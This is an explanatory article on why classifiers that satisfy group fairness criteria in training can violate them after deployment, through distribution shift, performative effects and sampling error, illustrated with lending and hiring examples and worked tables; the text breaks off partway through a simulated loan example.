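# Why a classifier that is fair in training can become unfair after deployment

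## Group fairness criteria and what a training-time guarantee covers

A risk predictor is a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan or stay in a job. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use these models to help make decisions about people. Because these decisions can affect groups protected by anti-discrimination law unequally, researchers have proposed group fairness criteria, which require some statistic of the model's output, such as the share of applicants it approves, to be equal across demographic groups. A developer can train a model to meet such a criterion and confirm on test data that it does, but the model may still violate the criterion after deployment, even if nobody alters the model. One reason is that acting on predictions can change the people the model is later applied to, or their outcomes.

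### Prediction and decision

In a mortgage application, the applicant's features X include credit history, income and existing debts. A model turns X into a score S, and the prediction Ŷ is 1 if S is at least a cutoff c and 0 otherwise. Someone then decides whether to lend, with T = 1 if the applicant gets the loan. Some years later, the outcome Y is 1 if the borrower has repaid. Credit analysts often code default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, identifies this as a frequent source of confusion. In the lending and hiring examples below, 1 always stands for the good outcome.

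A classifier's prediction, Ŷ, can differ from the final decision, T. US mortgage lenders use automated underwriting systems that make recommendations without using race. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that lenders do not always follow these recommendations and often apply their own stricter standards. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. After the researchers controlled for the recommendations and observed risk factors, a gap of about 2 percentage points remained. They attribute at least part of this gap to risk factors missing from their data.

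Hiring has the same structure. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms filling similar low-skilled service jobs. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behavior at work, and a proprietary algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating (48, 32 and 20 percent of applicants). A manager saw the rating and chose whom to hire. The main outcome was how long workers stayed, with a median of 99 days. Managers who more often chose yellow applicants over green ones hired workers who left sooner. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of bias or mistaken judgment, but they could not see job offers, so they could not distinguish green applicants who declined an offer from those the manager passed over.

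A classifier's predictions can therefore be fair even when the decisions based on them are not. Suppose a classifier approves half of each of two groups, and loan officers follow it except for turning down one in ten of the approved applicants in the second group. The predicted approval rates are still equal, but loans go to 50 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second. Overrides also occur on a larger scale. According to *Managers versus Machines* (2022), managers in commercial lending assigned final ratings that differed substantially from the scorecard's preliminary ones, although their discretion seems to have shrunk over time. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues for separating the fairness of a model from the justice of decisions, partly because some scores only inform a human, which leaves no formal decision rule to analyze.

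### Four criteria and one example

In this section, A is a person's group, "qualified" means Y = 1, and "selects" means Ŷ = 1, where Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. The criteria below apply to Ŷ. They also apply to actual decisions when the decision maker always follows the classifier.

- **Demographic parity.** The classifier selects the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
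- **Equal opportunity.** The classifier selects the same share of the qualified people in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). This share is the true positive rate, or TPR.
- **Equalized odds.** Equal opportunity holds, and so does the matching equality for unqualified people: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). This second share is the false positive rate, or FPR.
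- **Predictive parity.** A given prediction is correct equally often in each group. The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A), and the negative predictive value, P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, A), each take the same value for a and b.

Papers define the last criterion differently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only equal positive predictive values. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, call the two-sided version above equality of predictive values.

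Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor violates it. Their own criteria use the recorded outcome as a measure of merit, though that record may reflect earlier injustice. *Classification* explains that ordinary training tends to produce scores that mean roughly the same thing in every group, at least when the features reveal group membership. Predictive parity requires something close to this, so imposing it may change little in practice.

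For a worked example, take 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In each group half would repay, so the base rate p (the share with Y = 1) is 0.5. The classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. Each group then looks like this:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Rejected | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

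The selection rate and the positive predictive value (PPV) follow from the base rate and the two error rates:

selection rate = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The negative predictive value is also 400/500 = 0.8. Since the two groups have identical tables, the classifier meets all four criteria at once.

A classifier that selects some qualified and some unqualified people can meet both equalized odds and predictive parity only if the groups have the same base rate. Equalized odds requires equal TPR and FPR across groups. When those are equal but base rates differ, the PPV, which is the share of selected people who are qualified, is lower in the group with the lower base rate, so predictive parity fails.

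Chouldechova proved this from an identity that rearranges the PPV formula:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · TPR

She applied the identity to COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk rating. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended (Y = 1). With those base rates, if PPV and TPR are equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants has to be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants.

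Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores that have not yet been converted into yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group (of the people scored 0.7, 70 percent have the outcome), people who have the outcome must receive the same average score in each group, and so must people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true.

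### A criterion belongs to a classifier and a population together

None of the rates in the table is a property of the classifier alone. Training fixes a rule f that assigns 0 or 1 to each set of features x. The true positive rate in group a is then

TPR = Σₓ f(x) · P(X = x | Y = 1, A = a)

and the second factor describes the applicants. If 80 percent of qualified people in a group score above the cutoff this year and 60 percent do next year, the group's TPR falls from 0.8 to 0.6 under exactly the same rule.

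Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this kind oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction. When all three variables are binary, that distribution consists of eight probabilities. For the example classifier, they are 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2 in each group. Anyone who has these numbers can check all four criteria without inspecting the model.

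In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) write disparity as a function Δ of a decision rule and a distribution. They show that for a fixed rule, Δ cannot change unless the distribution of features and outcomes changes within some group. A proof that Δ(f, P) = 0 for a rule f on the training population P does not by itself establish anything about Δ(f, P′) for any other population P′. Any conclusion about P′ requires a further assumption about how far it can be from P, and most of the paper derives upper bounds on disparity from such assumptions.

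### Three kinds of shift

Within a group, the joint distribution of features and outcomes factors in two ways:

P(X, Y | A) = P(X | A) · P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | A) · P(X | Y, A)

The standard kinds of distribution shift each hold one factor fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, P(X | A) changes and P(Y | X, A) does not. A lender that starts advertising to students will see more applicants with thin credit files, but an applicant with any given file is as likely to repay as before.

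Under **label shift**, the base rate P(Y | A) changes but P(X | Y, A) does not. For example, a smaller share of a group's loan applicants would repay, but the distribution of features stays the same among those who would repay and among those who would default.

Under **concept shift**, P(Y | X, A) changes but P(X | A) does not. The same people apply with the same files, but their chance of repaying has changed, perhaps because the loans now carry higher interest.

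These three types of shift are idealizations. They can overlap, and real changes may fit none of them exactly. Covariate shift usually changes the base rate too, because the base rate is an average of P(Y = 1 | X, A) over the features. Label shift generally changes both P(X | A) and P(Y | X, A). The types are still useful because each fairness criterion depends on particular factors. Demographic parity, for instance, does not involve Y, so concept shift cannot affect it.

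### When the population depends on the model

The usual theory of classification starts from one fixed distribution. *Classification* points out that this carries an easily missed assumption, that nothing anyone does on the basis of the features X can influence the outcome Y. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and replaces the single distribution with a map D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an institution makes decisions using a model with parameters θ. Prediction is performative when D(θ) varies with θ. The paper's motivating example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate in response, and so makes default more likely.

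Their toy model shows the mechanism. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability that Y = 1 is ½ + μX + εθX, where εθX is the effect of the prediction on the outcome. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, and suppose the developer trains on data from before any model was in use. The best fit is θ = 0.2, which gives predictions of 0.7 and 0.3. After deployment the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Now suppose the feedback operates in only one of two groups, and the classifier selects everyone with X = +1. Its PPV was 0.7 in both groups at training time, but after deployment it is 0.75 in the group with feedback and 0.7 in the other. Predictive parity no longer holds, even though every applicant has the same features as before.

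A fairness check on training data measures Δ(θ, D₀), where D₀ is the initial population, but Δ(θ, D(θ)) applies to the people the model goes on to judge. The map can act through either the features or the outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects for the bank. Higher interest changes the chance of default, and customers who know about the model may change their payment patterns to score better. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the special case with fixed features is called outcome performativity.

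Two features of D(θ) matter for lending and hiring. First, the map includes whatever people do with the score. Mishler and Dalmasso observe that in many high-stakes settings the law forbids automatic decisions and leaves the decision maker full discretion, so introducing a tool could in principle change decisions in any way. Two banks could therefore deploy the same θ and end up with different populations. Second, the map in its original form doesn't depend on history, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. That assumption fits poorly with a credit file that still shows last year's default.

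### Shift from other causes, and sampling error

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such shifts exogenous and those that follow from a model's deployment endogenous. For a hospital that predicts readmissions, an aging population is an exogenous shift. If staff follow up the patients whom the model flags and keep them out of hospital, the shift is endogenous, and it is a concept shift. A shift is exogenous if it would have happened in the same way had the institution deployed a different model or none. A recession, for example, raises defaults whichever θ a lender picks, so the lender cannot prevent the rise by picking a better one. A lender's records combine the effects of both kinds of shift and do not show which kind caused a drop in repayment.

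Exogenous shift alone can change a fairness measure. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict income from 2014 US Census data for individual states, then applied them to 2018 data. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap both changed, even though no one had used the classifiers to make decisions.

Sampling error can also make a fairness guarantee fail, even when the population has not changed. A model can look fair on a finite sample by luck or by overfitting. Suppose the true TPR is 0.8 in both groups and a test set has 100 qualified people from each. The standard error of the measured difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 0.057, so a gap of five or six percentage points could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 qualified people from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.006.

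Overfitting can also make a classifier less fair on new data than it was in training. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on the COMPAS data with gender as the protected attribute, using ordinary training and three methods that penalize unfairness. All four methods produced networks that were less fair on new data from the same source than on the training sample, most noticeably when the sample was small. Some of the fairness methods widened this gap, in certain cases to twice that of ordinary training. More data should reduce overfitting, but it would not have helped in the toy model above, where the developer could know D₀ exactly and still be wrong about D(θ).

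## Which criteria survive which changes in the population

A lender who expects a classifier to be fair in use because it was fair in training is assuming that later applicants resemble earlier ones. That assumption has four parts:

- Outcomes given features stay the same, so an applicant with a given file is as likely to repay as before. This is P(Y | X, A).
- Features stay the same within each group. This is P(X | A).
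- Base rates stay the same within each group. This is P(Y | A).
- The same people apply, and in particular each group makes up the same share of applicants. This is P(A).

These premises overlap. If the distribution of a group's features and its outcomes given those features both stay fixed, its base rate cannot change. If different kinds of people within a group start to apply, the group's features change, its outcomes given features change, or both do. The premise about applicants adds the relative size of the groups.

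No criterion needs all four premises. The table covers a frozen classifier, one that nobody retrains or adjusts after deployment. "Can fail" means that some shifts of that type, but not all, break the criterion.

| Criterion | What is enough to preserve it, if fixed in each group | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Group sizes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Features | Can fail | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
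| Equal opportunity | Features of qualified people | Can fail | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| Equalized odds | Features of qualified people and of unqualified people | Can fail | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| Predictive parity | Features and outcomes given features | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |

### Deriving the entries

The lender in the earlier example has 1,000 applicants in each group. We can reproduce the earlier numbers by assuming that each group's files fall into four bands of 250 people, who repay with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the classifier selects the top two bands. We then keep group a the same and change group b in one of three ways.

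| Group b | Base rate | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training (group a stays here) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Covariate shift: the bands now hold 100, 300, 300 and 300 people | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Label shift: the base rate falls to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Concept shift: the chance of repaying falls by 0.1 in every band | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

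**Demographic parity** compares selection rates. With f(x) again standing for the classifier's prediction,

selection rate = Σₓ f(x) · P(X = x | A = a)

Demographic parity compares the rates at which a classifier gives positive predictions to different groups. For a fixed classifier, these rates depend on each group's features, P(X | A), and not on the outcome Y, so concept shift has no effect on them. Mishler and Dalmasso prove this for the case in which a new tool changes decisions, and through them outcomes, without changing who applies. Covariate shift and label shift can both break demographic parity because they change P(X | A). Label shift does so by changing the proportion of qualified members in a group, whose features differ from those of unqualified members.

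**Equalized odds** compares Σₓ f(x) · P(X = x | Y = y, A = a) across groups, once for y = 1 and once for y = 0. Label shift holds these distributions fixed by definition. To see why the other shifts can break the criterion, use Bayes' rule:

P(X = x | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) · P(X = x | A = a) / P(Y = 1 | A = a)

Concept shift changes the first factor on the right, and covariate shift changes the second. In the concept-shift row, group b's true positive rate rises to 0.875, although the classifier made the same decisions about the same people. The fall in repayment reduced the number of qualified people from 400 to 350 among those selected and from 100 to 50 among those rejected, so those selected make up a larger share of the people who are still qualified.

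**Predictive parity** depends on both features and outcomes:

PPV = Σₓ f(x) · P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) · P(X = x | A = a) / Σₓ f(x) · P(X = x | A = a)

Covariate shift and concept shift each change one of these factors. For label shift it is easier to rearrange Chouldechova's identity in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] · [TPR / FPR]

Label shift leaves TPR/FPR alone and changes p, so it changes the PPV.

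Every formula above conditions on the group, so none of them contains P(A). If group b grows from half of all applicants to four-fifths and nothing changes inside either group, any criterion that held before still holds. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) calls this kind of change demographic shift and notes that it can occur together with covariate shift. A lender who opens branches in a new city could easily see both kinds of shift.

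The premises only have to hold for the features that the classifier uses. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) states the conditions for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds in terms of those features. In its simulated flu diagnosis task, sites differed in their age mix and in how well they measured body temperature. A classifier that ignored temperature, using only age group and exposure risk, stayed accurate as the sites diverged. But a stable classifier keeps whatever gap between groups it starts with, and this one violated equalized odds until the researchers imposed that criterion during training.

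### Calibrated scores under covariate shift

In the covariate-shift row, people in each band repay as often as before. A score equal to the true probability P(Y = 1 | X, A) therefore stays calibrated within each group, however the mix of applicants changes. Yet group b's PPV falls from 0.80 to 0.75, because the selected applicants now include 100 people from the 0.9 band and 300 from the 0.7 band, instead of 250 from each. Chouldechova pointed out that well-calibrated scores can fail predictive parity at a cutoff for this reason, and *Fairness Metrics* (2020) works through a similar case with two score values above the cutoff. The problem disappears if the score takes only two values, since everyone selected then has the same score.

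Scores from real models seldom equal each person's true probability, and ordinary calibration requires only that they be right on average among people with the same score. Suppose the 0.7 band contains equal numbers of salaried workers, who repay with probability 0.9, and seasonal workers, who repay with probability 0.5. The score is then calibrated. If the share of seasonal workers in the band rises, 0.7 becomes too high, even though neither group's repayment rate has changed.

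Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that a score be calibrated within many overlapping subpopulations at once. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) describes earlier results showing that such a score stays calibrated under covariate shift, provided the collection of subpopulations is rich enough to capture how the mix of applicants changed. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends such guarantees. These guarantees concern calibration, so they do not preserve predictive parity at a cutoff or equalized odds.

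There is some dispute about how much the loss of equalized odds matters here. After the covariate shift, the lender still applies one cutoff to accurate probabilities in both groups, yet the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.71. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that gaps in error rates reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of decisions. That seems right for detecting discrimination, since the lender has not changed its standard for anyone. But a regulator might have chosen equal opportunity to give people who would repay the same chance of a loan in either group, and that chance has become unequal.

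### The change must differ between groups

A fairness criterion that requires a statistic to be equal in two groups can still hold when that statistic shifts. The gap between the groups after deployment equals the gap in training plus the difference between the two groups' changes, so a gap of zero stays at zero if the statistic changes by the same amount in both groups. Mishler and Dalmasso make the same point about predictive values and error rates.

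In the label-shift row, group b's base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so 300 of its 1,000 applicants would repay and 700 would default. The classifier selects 240 of those who would repay and 140 of those who would default, which gives a selection rate of 380/1,000 = 0.38 and a PPV of 240/380, or about 0.63. Group a's selection rate is still 0.50 and its PPV is still 0.80, so demographic parity and predictive parity both fail, while equalized odds holds exactly. If group a's base rate had also fallen to 0.3, both groups would have a selection rate of 0.38 and a PPV of 0.63, and all four criteria would still hold even though a larger share of the lender's loans would default.

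Even an identical shift in both groups can change a statistic more in one group than in the other. Suppose the classifier is less accurate for group b, with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, perhaps because its members have less credit history. When both base rates are 0.5, it selects half of each group and satisfies demographic parity. If a recession then lowers both base rates to 0.3, the selection rate falls to 0.38 in group a but only to 0.46 in group b, a gap of 8 percentage points.

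### Base rates that move separately in each group

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study label shift in which each group's base rate (also called its prior probability) can change by a different amount, and group sizes can change too. They prove that a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds before the shift still satisfies it exactly afterward, whatever cutoffs it uses, even if they differ by group.

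For demographic parity, the selection rate is FPR + p · (TPR − FPR), a straight line in the base rate p with slope TPR − FPR. A classifier that satisfies the criterion before the shift therefore satisfies it afterwards only if

(TPR_a − FPR_a) · (change in p_a) = (TPR_b − FPR_b) · (change in p_b)

This would be a coincidence in most real cases. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that a classifier that does better than chance in both groups generally cannot satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates. The equation shows that parity can fail even when both base rates change by the same ratio, although an informal remark in their paper suggests otherwise. If both slopes are 0.6, and base rates fall from 0.5 to 0.25 in one group and from 0.4 to 0.2 in the other, selection rates fall by 15 and 12 percentage points.

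Asiaee and Aryan show that label shift can also break predictive parity. By the odds formula above, equal PPVs stay equal under label shift if and only if the odds of repaying, p/(1 − p), change by the same factor in both groups. The same is true of NPVs. In the example, group b's odds fell from 1 to 3/7 while group a's stayed at 1.

Since the error rates carry over, a lender can estimate the new base rate without waiting for anyone to repay. If the classifier now selects 38 percent of group b, then p = (0.38 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.3. The lender can also correct each old score s:

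new score = w₁s / [w₁s + w₀(1 − s)]

Here w₁ is the new base rate divided by the old one, and w₀ is the same ratio for the share who would default. In the example w₁ = 0.6 and w₀ = 1.4, so an old score of 0.9 becomes 0.79 and an old score of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

Asiaee and Aryan's procedure corrects the scores in this way and then picks a new cutoff for each group so that selection rates match. In a simulation where the two groups' base rates changed from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3, the unadjusted classifier had a demographic parity gap of 0.106. The procedure reduced the gap to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. Most of the improvement came from the new cutoffs, since choosing them with uncorrected scores reduced the gap to 0.023. However, the equalized odds gap grew from 0.029 to about 0.15, so a lender who restores demographic parity this way gives up equalized odds, which had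 survived the change in base rates.

The researchers also tested their predictions on real datasets, but they resampled the data so that label shift held by construction. The experiments therefore confirm the algebra, but they don't show how often a real change in base rates leaves the features of qualified and unqualified people unchanged.

The same contrast matters for methods that try to remove group information from a model's internal representation of each person. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions. One gives the representation the same distribution in every group, which produces demographic parity. The other matches the groups' distributions only among people with the same outcome, which produces equalized odds. Building on Asiaee and Aryan, they show that when base rates change separately in each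 group, matching within outcomes still holds but overall matching does not. They also use the known result that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the error rates must add up to at least 0.2, however good the features are.

### How large the gap can become

The bounds of Chen and colleagues put a number on how unfair a frozen classifier can become. As before, P is the training population and P′ the later one. Here Δ(f, P) is the absolute difference between the two groups' selection rates under rule f in population P. Their Theorem 4.1 covers demographic parity under covariate shift:

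Δ(f, P′) ≤ Δ(f, P) + Σ_g √( β_g · (1 − β_g) · Var[ω_g(X)] )

The sum runs over the groups g, and β_g is group g's selection rate in training. The weight ω_g(x) is P′(X = x | A = g) divided by P(X = x | A = g), so a weight of 1.2 means that applicants with features x have become 20 percent more common in the group. Var is the variance of this weight across the group's training applicants. It is zero if the distribution of features in the group has not changed.

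The proof starts by writing the change in a group's selection rate as the covariance between the weight and the decision. This covariance cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The decision is yes with probability β, so its variance is β(1 − β) and its standard deviation is √(β(1 − β)).

In the covariate-shift row above, group b's weights are 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2, with a variance of 0.12. The bound is √(0.25 × 0.12), or about 0.17, and the actual gap is 0.10. The bound is higher than the gap because it also includes movement between the two selected bands, which does not affect the selection rate. If both selected bands had shrunk to 200 people and both rejected bands had grown to 300, the bound would have been exactly 0.10. The factor β(1 − β) is largest when β is 0.5, so for a given variance, the guarantee is weakest for a classifier that selects half of a group.

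Theorem 5.2 covers demographic parity under label shift:

Δ(f, P′) ≤ Δ(f, P) + (|G| − 1) · Σ_g B_g · |TPR_g − FPR_g|

|G| is the number of groups, and B_g is the most by which group g's base rate can change. TPR_g and FPR_g are the group's error rates, which label shift leaves alone. In the example there are two groups, the training gap is zero, and only group b's base rate moves, by 0.2. The bound is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is exactly the gap between 0.50 and 0.38. This counts the pair of groups once, as the paper's proofs do. Read literally, the paper's definition of disparity sums over ordered pairs and would count the same gap twice.

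A more accurate classifier has a looser guarantee under this theorem, because TPR − FPR is larger. A perfect classifier has a difference of 1 and selects exactly the people who would repay, so if the base rate falls by 20 points, its selection rate does too. A classifier that picks people at random has a difference of 0, and its selection rate doesn't change with the base rate. Chen and colleagues call this a trade-off between accuracy and the transfer of fairness guarantees. It is a property of accurate classifiers under demographic parity, so a sharper proof would not remove it.

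The bound overestimates the gap when both groups change in the same direction, because it adds the sizes of their changes and ignores direction. If both base rates fall from 0.5 to 0.3, the bound allows a gap of 0.24, but the actual gap is zero. If one rises to 0.7 while the other falls to 0.3, the selection rates are 0.62 and 0.38, and the actual gap of 0.24 matches the bound. The bound is therefore very pessimistic for a lender worried about a general recession, but fairly precise for one worried about a shock to a single group.

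Equal opportunity under covariate shift has no comparably simple formula. Chen and colleagues first find the lowest and highest true positive rate each group could have, then take the combination with the largest gap between groups. A lender can add the covariate-shift and label-shift bounds together to cover a mixture of the two only if it knows what the population looked like between the two shifts.

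### Fairness as stability when group sizes change

Changing group sizes leaves the gaps between groups alone, but it can move the lender's overall selection rate. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, build a definition of fairness on this. Let π be the share of applicants who belong to group 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the selection rates of groups 0 and 1. Then

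overall selection rate = r₀ + π · (r₁ − r₀)

Demographic parity means that the two groups' selection rates, r₀ and r₁, are equal. The overall selection rate stays the same as group 1's share of the population, π, changes exactly when this holds. In their example, a model selects 80 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1. As π goes from 0 to 1, the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the size of the slope is 0.4, which equals the demographic parity gap. The gap is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the overall rate can change as π does. Equal opportunity has the same form, with true positive rates in place of selection rates and π as group 1's share of qualified people.

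This definition adds nothing new for a classifier that meets the criterion perfectly, but it does when fairness is approximate or when an institution also cares about the overall rate. Taturyan and colleagues train a mixture of classifiers, each fitted to data reweighted to a different group composition, and require the overall rate to stay near a chosen target. They prove a guarantee that holds for a range of compositions at once, though it weakens for compositions far from the average used in training.

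The method was tested by training a classifier on census data from California and applying it to 11 other states with different racial compositions. It stayed closer to the target than the other methods tested. The rate still varied somewhat, and the paper's explanation is that the states differ in more than group sizes. On another income dataset, under demographic parity, the method lost more accuracy than the others when the permitted unfairness was low.

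The version for demographic parity assumes that features and outcomes within each group stay fixed, which is a serious restriction for lending and hiring. The classifier in the running example has a slope of zero in training, so it is perfectly stable by this definition, but it develops a 12-point gap when group b's base rate falls.

### Real shifts are often mixed

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, looked at what kind of shift occurs in practice. They trained a model to recognize skin conditions from photographs, using cases from a teledermatology service in two US states, and applied it to cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups went from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. (A prediction counted as accurate if the right condition was among the model's top three.)

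Statistical tests then showed that the Colombian patients were older, that some conditions were more or less common than in the training population among patients of the same age and sex, and that the images differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. None of the assumptions that would guarantee transfer held. Schrouff and colleagues note that a single cause can produce several shifts at once. A new imaging device, for example, may change both the images and which patients get photographed.

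This makes it risky to rely on a guarantee from one column of the table. Suppose a lender sees group b's selection rate fall to 0.40 and assumes label shift, when the real cause is the covariate shift in the worked example. The formula for the new base rate gives (0.40 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.33, but the true rate is 0.42. The lender would also wrongly believe that equalized odds still holds. Singh and colleagues point out that the condition for demographic parity can be tested using only the new applicants' features and group membership, but testing the conditions for equal opportunity and equalized odds requires outcomes from the new population. For a mortgage lender, those outcomes may take years to arrive.

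## Decisions that change the outcome being predicted

In the lender's concept-shift example, every applicant's chance of repaying fell by 0.1. One possible cause is the classifier itself, because lenders who act on its predictions can change what happens to applicants. Mishler and Dalmasso study this mechanism on its own. In their setup, the same kinds of people apply before and after deployment, with the same features and the same response to a loan. Changing only the decisions is enough to break equalized odds and predictive parity.

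### Potential outcomes

Suppose a loan applicant hopes to buy a home, and let Y = 1 if she owns one within a set number of years. She has two potential outcomes, Y¹ if she gets the loan and Y⁰ if she doesn't, but nobody can observe both. An applicant with wealthy parents may buy a home either way (Y⁰ = Y¹ = 1), while another may buy one only with the loan (Y⁰ = 0, Y¹ = 1).

The argument needs two assumptions:

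- **A1.** Y = (1 − T)·Y⁰ + T·Y¹, where T is again the loan decision. The recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision she actually received, and other people's loans make no difference to it.
- **A2.** The joint distribution of group, features, prediction and both potential outcomes is the same before and after deployment. So is the distribution of any unrecorded characteristics that matter.

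A1 would fail if many new mortgages pushed up local house prices, because one applicant's chance of buying would depend on how many others got loans. Mishler and Dalmasso label A2 "no covariate shift", but it is stronger than that because it also requires the way people respond to a loan to stay the same.

Let W stand for everything, recorded or not, that influences both the decision and the outcome. It might include savings that a loan officer hears about in an interview. Among people with the same W, who gets the loan is as good as random. The treatment propensity π(W) is the share of them who get it. A1 then gives

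P(Y = 1 | W) = [1 − π(W)] · P(Y⁰ = 1 | W) + π(W) · P(Y¹ = 1 | W)

The observed outcome is a mixture of the two potential outcomes, in proportions that the decision makers set. Under A2 only π can change, so

change in P(Y = 1 | W) = [change in π(W)] · [P(Y¹ = 1 | W) − P(Y⁰ = 1 | W)]

The last factor is the effect of the loan. If a loan raises a group's chance of owning a home from 0.30 to 0.81, and lenders raise the group's approval rate from 0.3 to 0.9, its observed ownership rate rises by 0.6 × 0.51, or about 0.31. The group's features have not changed, so this is a concept shift.

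### Why some rates change and others do not

The classifier's selection rates depend only on features, so they stay the same and its predictions still satisfy demographic parity. However, lenders' actual loan approval rates can become unequal.

The people the classifier selects are also the same as before, but their outcomes may not be:

change in PPV = average, over selected people, of (change in approval rate × effect of the loan)

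Similarly, if rejection changes the rate of positive outcomes among rejected people, the negative predictive value changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The effect on error rates is less direct because they group people by outcome. If a loan turns a non-owner into an owner, she moves from the denominator of the false positive rate to that of the true positive rate, even though the classifier's prediction for her has not changed.

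Predictive parity fails if these changes differ between the groups, either because lenders change their approvals more in one group or because they change approvals equally but loans help one group more.

Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, describe Mishler and Dalmasso's result as showing that fairness at training time "virtually ensures" a violation after deployment. Mishler and Dalmasso claim only that a fair predictor may become unfair, and the formulas support this weaker claim. If loan officers ignore the tool, nothing changes. If they respond to it, the changes in both groups would be exactly equal only by coincidence, but the resulting gap could still be too small to matter.

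### Two simulated loan examples

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate the mechanism with simulated loan applicants. In group 0, 80 percent have high incomes, compared with 60 percent in group 1. A loan multiplies an applicant's odds of becoming a homeowner by 10. Before deployment, lenders treat both groups alike:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of owning a home without the loan | 0.30 | 0.80 |
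| Chance of owning a home with the loan | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Approval rate before deployment | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Resulting ownership rate | 0.45 | 0.94 |

The first classifier uses income alone. Its estimates are the two ownership rates in the last row, so with a cutoff of one half it classifies high-income applicants as positive and everyone else as negative. The PPV is 0.94 and the NPV is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 in both groups, so predictive parity holds.

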